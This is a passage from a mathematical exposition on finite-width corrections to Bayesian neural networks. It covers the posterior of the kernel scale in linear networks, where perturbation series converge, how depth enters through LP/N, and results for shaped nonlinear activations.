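The factor $1-g_k$ is the fraction of the component that the infinite-width network misses. Once the data determine a component, any reasonable kernel predicts it correctly, and changing the kernel's scale makes no difference. Naveh and colleagues find the same structure for general networks. In the equivalent-kernel approximation, their correction depends on the target only through the infinite-width errors and vanishes if those errors are zero.

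The example with equal eigenvalues shows both behaviours at once. Keep $d=1000$, $\sigma^2=1$ and total power 4, but raise the width to $N=100{,}000$ so that the first-order theory is accurate throughout:

| Examples $P$ | Kernel shift | Share of target missed at infinite width | Change in prediction, as share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005 | 95% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 62% | 0.08% |
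| 10,000 | 0.023 | 9.9% | 0.21% |
| 100,000 | 0.029 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The kernel shift rises and levels off. The change in the prediction rises, peaks near 10,000 examples and then falls as $1/P$. The growth at small $P$ is faster than linear here, so this part of the curve depends on the network and the task. The last row has ten examples per unit, but the kernel has moved by only 3% because the network has 100 units for every mode.

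The decline as $1/P$ requires a target that the network can finish learning. Naveh and colleagues derive it for targets made of finitely many eigenfunctions. With a power-law spectrum there are always more components to learn, and those at the boundary, near $k_T$, are half learned however large the dataset. In the example where target and kernel follow the same power law, the squared error falls as $P^{-\delta}$ with $\delta=a/(1+a)$. The kernel shift grows as $P^{1-\delta}/N$. Multiplying by the typical error gives a change in the prediction of order

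$$\frac{P^{\,1-3\delta/2}}{N}.$$

This is smaller by a factor of $P$ than the count based on pairs, because the kernel's eigenvalue at the boundary is about $\sigma^2/P$. The correction to the prediction therefore declines with more data if $\delta>2/3$, instead of $4/3$. All the exponents between 0.26 and 0.58 are still below that threshold, so for such tasks the correction keeps growing at fixed width. If the width grows as $\sqrt P$, the change in the prediction grows only for $\delta<1/3$, and the kernel shift for $\delta<1/2$. This is a milder conclusion than the one Ringel and colleagues draw from the count of $P^2$, but it does rest on a particular form for the spectrum and the target. (They also point out that first-order theory gives useful advice on transferring training settings between networks of different sizes, even where the series should not converge.)

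A small change in the mean prediction does not show that the network as a whole is close to its infinite-width limit. In a linear network without label noise, the factor $s$ cancels from the predicted mean, but the predicted variance is proportional to $s$. With 1,000 units, 100 linearly independent training inputs and $r=4$, the infinite-width formula gives the exact mean but, to first order, understates the variance by a factor of 1.3.

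The hidden layer can move even when $s$ does not. In the same noise-free linear network, the average hidden kernel is $K+(yy^{\mathsf T}-K)/N$, so each entry changes by only about $1/N$. In the direction $v=K^{-1}y$, which matters for fitting the labels, those small changes add up:

$$\frac{v^{\mathsf T}\langle\hat K\rangle v}{v^{\mathsf T}Kv}=1+\frac{rP-1}{N}.$$

For typical labels ($r=1$), the effective scale stays at 1 on average and the mean prediction does not change, but the hidden kernel grows by about $P/N$ in this direction.

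## Checking the estimate on a linear network that can be solved exactly

For noise-free labels, first-order theory predicts that training shifts the mean kernel scale from 1 to $1+\alpha(r-1)$, where $\alpha=P/N$ is the load. We can check this estimate in the linear network with one hidden layer, because the posterior of $s$ has an exact formula there. Suppose the $P$ training inputs are linearly independent, which requires $P\le d$. Then the kernel matrix $K$ is invertible, and a linear function can fit any set of labels exactly.

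### The posterior of the kernel scale

Before training, $Ns$ has a chi-squared distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom, so the prior density of $s$ is proportional to $s^{N/2-1}e^{-Ns/2}$. For a given $s$, the labels are Gaussian with covariance $sK$. The determinant of $sK$ contributes a factor $s^{-P/2}$ to their density, and the quadratic form in the exponent is $y^{\mathsf T}(sK)^{-1}y=rP/s$. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives

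$$p(s\mid y)\;\propto\;s^{(N-P)/2-1}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{Ns}{2}-\frac{rP}{2s}\Big).$$

This is a generalised inverse Gaussian distribution, and its moments are ratios of Bessel functions. The formula holds at every width and depends on the labels only through $r$. *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian neural networks* (2021) derives this posterior as part of a more general result for networks with several outputs. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) derives an equivalent exact solution by a different method. Its formulas use Meijer G-functions, a large family of special functions. For one hidden layer, these reduce to Bessel functions.

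The average of $s$ also satisfies a simple exact relation. The function $s\,p(s\mid y)$ vanishes at zero and at infinity, so its derivative integrates to zero, which gives

$$\langle s\rangle=1-\alpha+\alpha r\,\Big\langle\frac1s\Big\rangle.$$

### The peak for large networks and datasets

When $N$ and $P$ are both large, the posterior is narrow and its peak determines everything to leading order. Apart from a factor $1/s$, which does not matter in this limit, the posterior is

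$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac N2\Big[s-(1-\alpha)\log s+\frac{\alpha r}{s}\Big]\Big).$$

The derivative of the bracket is zero when $1-(1-\alpha)/s-\alpha r/s^2=0$. Multiplying by $s^2$ gives a quadratic equation and its positive root:

$$s^2-(1-\alpha)s-\alpha r=0,\qquad s=\frac{1-\alpha+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha r}}{2}.$$

The exact relation for $\langle s\rangle$ leads to the same equation once $s$ fluctuates so little that $\langle1/s\rangle$ is close to $1/\langle s\rangle$.

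Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, obtained this result without starting from a random scale. They integrated out the weights one layer at a time, beginning with the readout, and let $N$, $P$ and $d$ go to infinity at fixed ratios. Their calculation, which also covers several hidden layers, produces a number $u$ that multiplies the kernel. For one hidden layer and the weight variances used here, $u$ satisfies

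$$1-u=\alpha\Big(1-\frac ru\Big),$$

which is the quadratic equation with $u=s$. In their derivation, $u$ first appears as an auxiliary integration variable. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* gives it a concrete meaning by recovering the same equation from an exact integral over the network's random scale. The large-network theorem of Hanin and Zlokapa also reduces to this equation.

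Rearranging the quadratic shows how the prior and the data compete:

$$\frac{s-1}{r-s}=\frac{P}{Ns}.$$

The scale lies between 1, its value at infinite width, and $r$, the value that best fits the labels. It stays near 1 when $P$ is much smaller than $N$, equals $\sqrt r$ at $P=N$, and approaches $r$ when $P$ is much larger than $N$.

The value of $s$ changes smoothly through $P=N$, even though the hidden weights must start adapting to the data there. With fewer examples than units, the readout weights alone can almost always fit the labels using random hidden weights. With more examples than units, the hidden kernel $\hat K$ is singular, so the hidden weights have to adapt as well. Li and Sompolinsky point out that the predictions still vary smoothly with $\alpha$, because they depend on the input kernel $K$, which remains invertible up to $P=d$.

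### The series against the exact root

Expanding the root in powers of the load gives

$$s=1+\alpha(r-1)-\alpha^2r(r-1)+\alpha^3r(r-1)(2r-1)-\dots$$

The first correction is the estimate computed from the kernel matrix and the labels. Each later correction includes only the highest power of $P$ at its order in $1/N$. For example, the full coefficient of $1/N^2$ in $\langle s\rangle$ is $-r(r-1)P^2+2rP$, and the $2rP$ term is negligible for large $P$ unless $r$ is very close to 1.

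For labels with $r=4$, the series compares with the exact root as follows:

| Load $\alpha$ | Exact $s$ | One correction | Two corrections | Three corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.029 | 1.030 | 1.029 | 1.029 |
| 0.05 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | −8.00 | 76.0 |

The first correction is enough when there is one example per hundred units. At one example per two units, it is more than twice the true shift, and adding the second correction makes the estimated scale negative, which is impossible because the scale is a squared length.

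The first-order estimate errs in a predictable direction. The quadratic equation is equivalent to

$$s-1=\frac{\alpha(r-1)}{s+\alpha}.$$

The denominator is always greater than 1, because $s=1-\alpha+\alpha r/s$ is greater than $1-\alpha$. For large $N$ and $P$, the first-order estimate therefore has the right sign and overstates the size of the shift. This makes the estimate an upper limit in this network, so a small estimate guarantees a small shift.

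Adding more terms helps only at small loads. A power series converges up to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function is singular. Here the singularities are the points where the expression under the square root vanishes:

$$(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha r=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\alpha=-\big(\sqrt r\mp\sqrt{r-1}\big)^2.$$

For $r>1$ both points are negative. No network has a negative load, but a power series has the same radius of convergence in every direction. (In the same way, the series for $1/(1+x)$ fails beyond $x=1$ because of the singularity at $x=-1$.) The nearer point gives the radius

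$$\alpha_{\max}=\big(\sqrt r-\sqrt{r-1}\big)^2,$$

which is about 0.07 for $r=4$. With 1,000 units, the series converges for up to 71 examples. At a load of 0.1, just outside the radius, the successive corrections are 0.30, −0.12, 0.084, −0.073, 0.071 and −0.075, and from then on they grow. The best partial sum is still 3% away from the root.

When $r$ is large, the radius is close to $1/(4r)$, so convergence requires $y^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}y$ to be less than about $N/4$. If $r<1$, the two singular points are complex numbers of modulus 1, so the series converges up to $P=N$. If $r=1$, the root is exactly 1 at every load.

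Adding data can raise $r$ as well as $\alpha$. If the inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates and the labels are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, the average of $r$ is about $1/(1-P/d)$, which grows without limit as $P$ approaches $d$ and $K$ becomes nearly singular. For $d=1000$, 500 examples give $r\approx2$, and the series converges for networks wider than about 2,900 units. With 900 examples, $r\approx10$ and the required width is about 34,000, almost twelve times as large. Li and Sompolinsky found that $r$ diverges in the same way when the labels come from a linear function plus noise.

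### Two widths with the same load

The quadratic equation contains $N$ and $P$ only through their ratio. A network with 100 units and 10 examples therefore has the same leading correction as one with 10,000 units and 1,000 examples, provided that $r$ is the same. For $r=4$:

| | $N=100$, $P=10$ | $N=10{,}000$, $P=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of $s$ before training | 0.14 | 0.014 |
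| Mean of $s$ after training | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Standard deviation of $s$ after training | 0.14 | 0.014 |

Before training, the wider network is much closer to a Gaussian process. After training, both networks have moved the same distance from the infinite-width value of 1. That distance is 1.6 prior standard deviations for the narrow network and 16 for the wide one.

### Why the threshold is near $P=N$

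In an untrained network, $f^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}f/P$ estimates the scale $s$ from $P$ outputs with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/P}$. The scale varies between networks by about $\sqrt{2/N}$, so the departure from a Gaussian process becomes detectable once $P$ approaches $N$.

The variance of the estimate makes the comparison exact. At infinite width it is $2/P$, and at finite width it is

$$\frac2P+\frac2N+\frac4{PN}=\frac2P\Big(1+\alpha+\frac2N\Big).$$

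At one example per ten units, the finite width adds about 10% to the variance. At $P=N$ it doubles it.

Suppose an observer who knows $K$ and $N$ receives $P$ outputs of one random function and has to guess whether it came from a finite or an infinite network, with both equally likely. The best rule uses only $f^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}f$, because the ratio of the two densities depends only on this quantity. For large networks, the rule is right 51% of the time at a load of 0.1, 58% at a load of 1, 76% at 10 and 90% at 100. The observer therefore does little better than chance until there are at least as many outputs as units.

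The same comparison determines how much a network learns about its scale. For typical labels, the posterior variance of $s$ is about $2/(N+P)$, as if the prior contributed $N$ observations and the data $P$. At a load of 0.1 and $r=4$, the data have a tenth of the prior's weight, but they move $s$ by 23% because they favor a scale of 4.

### Which predictions change

Without label noise, $s$ cancels from the mean prediction, so the infinite-width formula for the mean is exact at every width. Hanin and Zlokapa explain this geometrically. A linear network computes $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ for some vector $\theta$. The labels fix the part of $\theta$ that lies in the span of the training inputs. The perpendicular part remains equally likely to point in any direction, so it contributes nothing to the mean. At infinite width, the coordinates of $\theta$ are independent, so the labels carry no information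 about the perpendicular part. At finite width, all coordinates share the factor $\sqrt s$, so the labels give information about the length of the perpendicular part.

That length sets the predictive variance. Since the mean is the same for every $s$, averaging over $s$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}f(x_*)=\langle s\rangle\,\big(K(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}k_*\big).$$

For $r=4$ and a load of 0.5, the infinite-width formula understates the finite network's variance by a factor of 1.69. If the target is a typical function with four times the prior variance, the correct factor would be 4, so the finite network's error bars are too narrow, but less so than the infinite network's.

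The expected squared error of a single sampled network is the squared error of the mean plus this variance, so width affects the error only through $s$. Wider networks have a lower error if $r>1$ and a higher error if $r<1$. Li and Sompolinsky derived this rule, and in their simulations of linear networks over a range of widths, the error moved in the predicted direction in both regimes.

The evidence also changes. This is the probability density that a network assigns to the training labels before seeing them, and Bayesian model comparison uses it to choose between architectures. Integrating over $s$ gives

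$$p(y)\;\propto\;R^{(N-P)/2}\,\mathcal K_{(N-P)/2}\big(\sqrt N\,R\big),\qquad R^2=y^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}y,$$

where $\mathcal K$ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind. For very large $R$ the density falls roughly as $e^{-\sqrt N R}$, more slowly than a Gaussian. (*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* describes the outputs as having a multivariate Student distribution, whose density falls as a power of $R$. That form is correct for the Fourier transform of the density, but not for the density itself.)

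Unlike the scale, the total error in the log evidence grows with the dataset even at a fixed load. In the case with 100 units and 10 examples, the infinite-width formula underestimates the density of the labels by a factor of about 4. With 10,000 units and 1,000 examples, it underestimates the density by a factor of about $10^{67}$. The error in the logarithm is about 0.15 per example in both cases, but the second dataset has a hundred times as many examples.

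The hidden kernel has an exact formula too. Fix the readout vector $a$ and split the $N$-dimensional space of hidden activations into the direction of $a$ and the $N-1$ directions perpendicular to it. Fitting the labels forces the activations along $a$ to equal $y/\sqrt s$. The labels place no constraint on the perpendicular activations, which keep their prior covariance $K$. Averaging over all directions gives

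$$\langle\hat K\rangle=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)K+\frac1N\Big\langle\frac1s\Big\rangle\,yy^{\mathsf T}.$$

The first-order result of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues is the case $\langle1/s\rangle=1$, and the formula of Li and Sompolinsky replaces the average by its value at the peak. In the direction $v=K^{-1}y$, where the small changes to the entries add up, the exact relation for $\langle s\rangle$ gives

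$$\frac{v^{\mathsf T}\langle\hat K\rangle v}{v^{\mathsf T}Kv}=\langle s\rangle+\alpha-\frac1N.$$

For $r=4$ and a load of 0.5, the hidden kernel in this direction grows by a factor of about 2.2. First-order theory predicts a factor of 3.

### What nonlinear networks add

In a nonlinear network the random kernel changes shape as well as scale, so the mean prediction can change even without label noise. The smallest possible dataset is enough to show this. Train a ReLU network with one hidden layer on a single noise-free example, and test it on a perpendicular input of the same length. To first order, the formula for the corrected mean gives

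$$\frac{\bar f(x_*)}{\bar f_{\text{GP}}(x_*)}\approx1-\frac{r-3}{N}.$$

At $N=100$, the finite width raises the prediction by 2% for a label with $r=1$ and lowers it by 1% for a label with $r=4$.

The linear example also cannot show that $P=N$ is the threshold for other networks. A nonlinear kernel can differ from its infinite-width form in many ways besides scale, and some of those differences may show up in the outputs with fewer examples. The radius of convergence does not carry over either, because it comes from the square root in one particular equation. The linear example also requires $P\le d$, whereas a nonlinear network can often fit far more examples than its inputs have coordinates. *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian neural networks* acknowledges that its method would not extend easily to nonlinear networks. Li and Sompolinsky applied a single rescaling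 factor to ReLU networks as well, but as an approximation that they tested by simulation and did not derive.

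## Adding depth

A linear network with $L$ hidden layers is exactly an infinite one with kernel $sK$, where the scale $s=s_1s_2\cdots s_L$ is now a product of independent random factors, one per layer. Each factor has mean 1 and variance $2/N$, as with one hidden layer, so the product has mean 1 and variance

$$\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)^L-1\approx\frac{2L}{N}.$$

To first order, training shifts $s$ by its variance times the slope of the log-likelihood at $s=1$. The slope depends on the labels and on $K$ but not on depth, so the shift gains a factor of $L$. Without label noise,

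$$\langle s\rangle-1\approx\frac{LP}{N}\,(r-1).$$

With label noise, the earlier formula for one hidden layer also gains a factor of $L$, and the relevant ratio becomes $L$ times the number of learned modes, divided by $N$.

For an untrained network's output at one input, only $L/N$ matters. That ratio measures how much the output's scale varies from network to network, and $P$ measures how strongly the labels influence that scale. The previous section applied Hanin and Zlokapa's exact solution for linear networks to the case of one hidden layer. They interpret $LP/N$ as the number of training examples divided by the number of directions that the prior does not suppress. A product of $L$ random $N\times N$ matrices shrinks most directions almost to nothing and leaves roughly $N/L$ of them at an appreciable size. The argument is heuristic because the theorem behind it describes the bulk of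 the singular values, while the $N/L$ estimate concerns the largest ones.

The factor of $L$ depends on each layer having its own weights. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step, so its fluctuations reinforce each other. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) derives an exact formula for the mean squared signal in an untrained linear recurrence with complex Gaussian weights, and finds that the infinite-width value is no longer accurate once the number of steps reaches about $\sqrt N$. With $N = 1{,}000$ units, the mean squared signal after 100 steps is 14 times its infinite-width value. With independent layers, the signal would stay at that value.

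### The exact solution for deep linear networks

Hanin and Zlokapa solve the noise-free linear network with one output for every depth, every choice of widths and every set of linearly independent training inputs. The exact formulas are hard to read, but for large $N$ and $P$ the posterior of $s$ is narrow and its peak is easy to find. The logarithm of the joint posterior of the factors is, to leading order,

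$$-\frac N2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(s_\ell-1-\log s_\ell\big)-\frac P2\Big(\log s+\frac rs\Big).$$

At the peak all factors take the same value $u$, so $s=u^L$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u-1=\frac PN\Big(\frac rs-1\Big).$$

For $L=1$ this is the quadratic equation of the previous section. Hanin and Zlokapa derive an equivalent equation from their exact solution and work out what happens when depth grows as well. The two deeper regimes below use the same weight variances as here, which keep the prior mean of $s$ at 1.

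| Held fixed as $N$ and $P$ grow | Equation for the kernel scale |
|---|---|
| $L$ and $P/N$ | $s=u^L$, with $u$ as above |
| $LP/N$, while $L$ grows and $P/N$ and $L/N$ go to zero | $\log s=\dfrac{LP}{N}\Big(\dfrac rs-1\Big)$ |
| $L/N$ and $P/N$ | $s=r$ |

In the middle row, depth and data enter only through $LP/N$, so doubling the depth has the same effect on $s$ as doubling the dataset at the same $r$. Hanin and Zlokapa call this ratio the effective depth of the posterior. The scale rises from 1 towards $r$ as the ratio grows. In the last row, $LP/N$ is infinite and the scale is the one that best fits the labels.

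The same ratio determines where the perturbative series converges. For $r=4$, expanding the solution of the middle row in powers of $LP/N$ gives a series that converges only for $LP/N$ up to about 0.10, close to the limit of 0.07 for one hidden layer. The maximum number of examples is therefore almost inversely proportional to depth. With 100,000 units, the series converges for up to about 7,200 examples at $L=1$ and about 500 at $L=20$.

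### One width, two depths

The table compares one hidden layer with twenty for $N=1000$, $P=100$ and $r=4$. The rows marked "exact" give the leading order for large $N$ and $P$.

| | $L=1$ | $L=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L/N$ | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of $s$ before training | 0.045 | 0.20 |
| $LP/N$ | 0.1 | 2 |
| Scale after training, first order | 1.30 | 7.0 |
| Scale after training, exact | 1.23 | 2.66 |
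| Gain in log evidence over infinite width, first order | 22.5 | 450 |
| Gain in log evidence over infinite width, exact | 16 | 64 |

Both networks look wide by the usual measure, the ratio of width to depth, which is 50 even for the deeper one. Yet the infinite-width formula understates the deeper network's predictive variance by a factor of 2.66. First-order theory is no more accurate for that network, since it predicts a scale of 7 when $s$ cannot exceed $r=4$ at the peak. The infinite-width mean is still exact at both depths.

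Why does the evidence rise with depth? A deeper network has a broader prior on $s$, so it pays a smaller penalty for a scale that suits the labels. In the regime of fixed $LP/N$, Hanin and Zlokapa find

$$\frac{\partial\log p(y)}{\partial(LP/N)}=\frac P4\Big(\frac rs-1\Big)^2,$$

which is never negative. This is the leading order in $P$. When $r=1$ it vanishes, and the smaller terms show a slight loss: spreading the prior over scales that the labels do not need divides the evidence by about $\sqrt{1+LP/N}$, or 1.7 for twenty layers. Depth costs little when the infinite-width prior already has the right scale and gains a lot when it does not.

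Hanin and Zlokapa read this as a principled reason to prefer deep networks. For linear networks the reason is narrow, because depth only determines one number, which can be computed directly from $K$ and $y$. At any fixed depth, setting the variance parameter of every layer to $r^{1/(L+1)}$ also maximises the evidence and gives the same predictions as an infinitely deep network.

### Nonlinear layers that are almost linear

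Repeating an ordinary nonlinearity through many layers destroys the signal. Tanh, for example, returns a number smaller in magnitude than its input, so with standard weights the activations shrink layer by layer and the network's output tends to zero for every input. The theory of deep nonlinear networks therefore uses shaped activations, which approach the identity as depth increases, so their total effect over all layers stays finite.

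Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, take

$$\phi(z)=z+\frac{\psi}{3L}z^3,$$

where $\psi$ sets the strength of the nonlinearity. When $N$ is much larger than $L$ and $P$, learning reduces to regression with a fixed kernel, whose features are

$$x_\psi=\Big(1-2\psi\,\frac{|x|^2}{d}\Big)^{-1/2}\frac{x}{\sqrt d}.$$

This kernel changes the length of each input but not its direction. If all inputs have the same length, it is a multiple of the linear kernel, which shows how weak the nonlinearity is.

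The first correction in $1/N$ is cubic in these features. For reasonably well-conditioned data ($\operatorname{tr}K^{-1} \ll P^2$), Hanin and Zlokapa find that noise-free learning stays in the fixed-kernel regime only if $LP/N$ goes to zero. For worse-conditioned data, the width $N$ must far exceed $L\operatorname{tr}K^{-1}$ to stay in this regime. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the correction is the same as for a deep linear network trained on $x_\psi$.

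A simple model of correlated inputs has a covariance whose $j$-th eigenvalue is $j^{-1-a}$, with $a>0$, and labels that lie along the $k$-th eigenvector alone. More depth then raises the evidence at first order only if $a<1$ and $k$ is much smaller than $P^{1/(1+a)}$. That is, the eigenvalues must not fall too steeply, and the labels must lie along one of the leading eigenvectors. In the linear case, depth helped without these conditions.

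They derive these results at what they call a physics level of rigour, for cubic activations only. Hanin and Jiang replace part of that derivation with proofs and cover more activations.

### The kernel as a random process

Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, follow the random kernel $\hat K_\ell$ from layer to layer. They build on Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, who derived a stochastic differential equation for this matrix in untrained networks and found by simulation that it closely matches finite ones. A smooth activation $\phi$ with $\phi(0)=0$ and $\phi'(0)=1$ becomes $h\,\phi(z/h)$, which approaches the identity as $h$ grows. For leaky ReLU the shaped version is

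$$z+\frac1h\big(c_+\max(z,0)+c_-\min(z,0)\big).$$

With $h=\sqrt{N/a}$ for a constant $a$, one layer changes the kernel by

$$\hat K_{\ell+1}-\hat K_\ell\approx\frac aN\,b(\hat K_\ell)+\frac1{\sqrt N}\,\hat K_\ell^{1/2}\,\xi_\ell\,\hat K_\ell^{1/2}.$$

The matrix $\xi_\ell$ is symmetric and Gaussian, with variance 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. It represents the noise from averaging over $N$ units. The function $b$ is the drift, a small systematic change due to the nonlinearity. For leaky ReLU, the drift leaves each input's own kernel value unchanged and makes different inputs gradually more alike.

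After $L$ layers, both terms have accumulated to a finite size if $L$ is proportional to $N$. Writing $t=\ell/N$ and letting $N$ and $L$ grow together gives

$$d\hat K_t=a\,b(\hat K_t)\,dt+\hat K_t^{1/2}\,dB_t\,\hat K_t^{1/2},\qquad 0\le t\le\frac LN,$$

where $B_t$ is a matrix-valued Brownian motion with the same pattern of variances. For smooth activations, the proof also needs $\frac34\phi''(0)^2+\phi'''(0)\le0$, which stops long activation vectors from growing without limit. Tanh satisfies this condition. Hanin and Jiang list softplus as well, but softplus expanded around zero has $\phi''(0)=\frac12$ and $\phi'''(0)=0$ after normalisation, so it fails.

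In a linear network the drift is zero. The quantity $v^{\mathsf T}\hat K_tv$ for a fixed vector $v$ then has a relative variance of about $2L/N$, whatever the value of $P$. The matrix as a whole moves much further. The noise $dB_t$ is a $P\times P$ random matrix, and its largest eigenvalues are about $\sqrt P$ times the size of a typical entry. Hanin and Jiang therefore measure depth by $\tau=Pt$, which turns the equation into

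$$d\hat K_\tau=c\,b(\hat K_\tau)\,d\tau+\frac1{\sqrt P}\,\hat K_\tau^{1/2}\,dB_\tau\,\hat K_\tau^{1/2},\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{LP}{N},$$

with $c=a/P$. The process now runs for a time $LP/N$.

The effect appears before any training. For perpendicular inputs of unit length, a short calculation shows that the eigenvalues of $\hat K$ in a linear network have mean 1 and variance about $LP/N$. In the example with $N=1000$ and $P=100$, their standard deviation is about 0.3 for one layer and 1.4 for twenty, while the scale along any direction chosen in advance varies by only 4% and 20%. *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit* (2026) derives the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues for products of Gaussian matrices, which is a free-probability version of the log-normal distribution.

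### What is proved, and in which order

Hanin and Jiang first hold $P$ fixed and send $N$ and $L$ to infinity with $L/N=\tau/P$, and only then let $P$ grow. Earlier results suggest, but do not prove, that sending all three to infinity together gives the same answer.

For fixed $P$ and positive label noise, the evidence and the predictive distribution of the actual network provably converge to the values computed from the stochastic equation. The change from adding one layer also provably converges to the equation's derivative in $\tau$, which justifies using the equation for a first-order expansion. The theorems give no rate of convergence, so they don't determine how wide a network must be for a given $P$.

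The equation itself has no known solution for general $\tau$ when both terms are present. It can be solved with the noise alone, which gives the deep linear network, or with the drift alone, which gives a fixed nonlinear kernel. To first order in $\tau$, the two effects simply add:

$$\frac{\partial\log p(y)}{\partial\tau}\bigg|_{\tau=0}=\frac{1}{4P}\Big[y^{\mathsf T}\Gamma^{-1}K\Gamma^{-1}y-\operatorname{tr}(K\Gamma^{-1})\Big]^2+c\,\frac{\partial}{\partial c'}\log p_{\text{kernel}}(y;c')\bigg|_{c'=0}.$$

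Here $p_{\text{kernel}}(y;c')$ is the evidence under the fixed kernel reached by following the drift for a time $c'$. The bracket in the first term also sets the shift of the kernel scale in a network with one hidden layer. Because it is squared, a mismatch in either direction makes depth useful. The second term can have either sign.

### When more depth raises the evidence

The criterion becomes explicit when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and have the same length. Take unit length, so that $K\approx I$, and define

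$$m=\frac1P\sum_\mu y_\mu^2,\qquad M=\frac1P\Big(\sum_\mu y_\mu\Big)^2.$$

Hanin and Jiang's conditions for smooth and leaky ReLU activations then reduce to a single one. A larger $LP/N$ raises the evidence, at first order, if

$$\frac14\Big(\frac{m}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}-\frac1{1+\sigma^2}\Big)^2+\frac{c\,g}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}\,(M-m)>0,$$

where $g=\phi''(0)^2/8$ for a smooth activation and $g=(c_+-c_-)^2/4\pi$ for leaky ReLU.

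The second term comes from the similarity that the drift adds between different inputs. It raises the evidence if the labels tend to share a sign and lowers it if they cancel. With no label noise, $c=1$ and $c_+-c_-=1$, $g\approx0.08$. If there are equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$ labels, the scale is already right, so the first term is zero. The second is $-0.08$, so depth lowers the evidence. If the labels are $\pm2$ instead, the terms are $2.25$ and $-0.32$, so depth raises the evidence. For tanh and other odd activations, $g=0$ and the criterion is the same as for a linear network.

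For random inputs, these conditions require $P$ to be much smaller than $d$, since otherwise $K$ is not close to the identity. They also require the labels to nearly cancel, with a sum of order $\sqrt P$. If the labels have a nonzero mean, $M$ grows in proportion to $P$ and the second term dominates.

### Why a data-dependent kernel gives the same predictions

For fixed $s$, the prediction of a linear network is Gaussian, so the full prediction is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. As $P$ grows at fixed $LP/N$, the labels determine $s$ more and more precisely, and the mixture narrows to a single Gaussian.

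The first-order calculation shows this directly. A distribution is Gaussian exactly when the logarithm of its characteristic function, $\mathbb E\,e^{-i\kappa f(x_*)}$, is quadratic in $\kappa$. Let $v$ be the infinite-width predictive variance without label noise. The part of the linear network's correction that depends on $\kappa$ is

$$\frac{\tau}{4P}\Big[\big(P(1-r)+\kappa^2v\big)^2-P^2(1-r)^2\Big]=\frac\tau2(1-r)\,v\,\kappa^2+\frac{\tau v^2}{4P}\,\kappa^4.$$

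The quartic term vanishes for large $P$. The quadratic term multiplies the variance by $1+(r-1)LP/N$, which agrees with the first-order shift of $s$. The nonlinear drift adds only the effect of a fixed kernel, which also keeps predictions Gaussian.

A single kernel method reproduces both effects. Start with the features of the fixed nonlinear kernel and split those of each input into a part that lies in the span of the training features and a part perpendicular to it. Then multiply the perpendicular part by

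$$1+\frac12(r-1)\frac{LP}{N}.$$

The new kernel depends on the training labels only through $r$. It leaves the mean prediction of the fixed kernel unchanged and corrects only the variance. It does not give the correct evidence, because it contains no prior over the scales the network could have had.

In the 2024 calculation, by contrast, the mean can move. For correlated data, the correction rescales each input according to its overlap with the data's covariance, by an amount proportional to $LP/N$. The two results are compatible because they scale the total nonlinearity differently. In the 2024 setup, it stays constant as $LP/N$ becomes small, so its interaction with the finite width appears at first order. Hanin and Jiang let it shrink in proportion to $LP/N$, so the interaction appears only at second order.

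### The restrictions

All these results require fewer training examples than input coordinates, so for digit images with 784 pixels they cover at most 783 examples. Hanin and Jiang's large-$P$ results also require all eigenvalues of the kernel matrix to stay of order 1. If the inputs share a common component, as images with positive pixel values do, the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to $P$, and different terms may dominate.

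The activations are very different from commonly used ones. In the example with $N=1000$, $P=100$ and $c=1$, the shaping factor is $h=\sqrt{N/cP}\approx3.2$. A shaped ReLU with $c_+=1$ and $c_-=0$ has slope 1 for negative inputs and 1.32 for positive ones, while an ordinary ReLU has slopes 0 and 1. Shaped tanh maps 1 to 0.97, compared with 0.76 for ordinary tanh.

The formulas also assume a single output. Hanin and Jiang expect their method to extend easily to a fixed number of outputs, but the data would then affect more than one scale. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* uses matrix-valued factors, through which training can change both the size of the outputs and the correlations between them.

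## What to compute when the correction is large

When the load $P/N$ is of order one, adding more terms to the series often makes the answer worse. The alternative is to keep every term of order $P/N$ at once by finding the peak of the integrand over kernels, where the data terms of order $P$ balance the prior term of order $N$.

The condition for the peak is self-consistent because the kernel determines how badly the network fits the labels, and this misfit determines how far the kernel moves. First-order theory computes the misfit once, using the infinite-width kernel. A self-consistent equation uses the misfit of the kernel after it has moved, so the unknown kernel appears on both sides and the equation usually has to be solved by iteration. The remaining errors should be small in $1/N$ or $1/P$, but this has not been proved for nonlinear networks.

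### Rescaling the kernel

The simplest version has a single unknown, the kernel scale $s$. Take a network with one hidden layer and any vector $t$ with one entry per training example. Averaging over the readout weights gives

$$\mathbb E\,e^{-i\,t\cdot f}=\Big(\mathbb E_w\,e^{-A_t^2/2N}\Big)^N,\qquad A_t=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}t_\mu\,\phi(w\cdot x_\mu).$$

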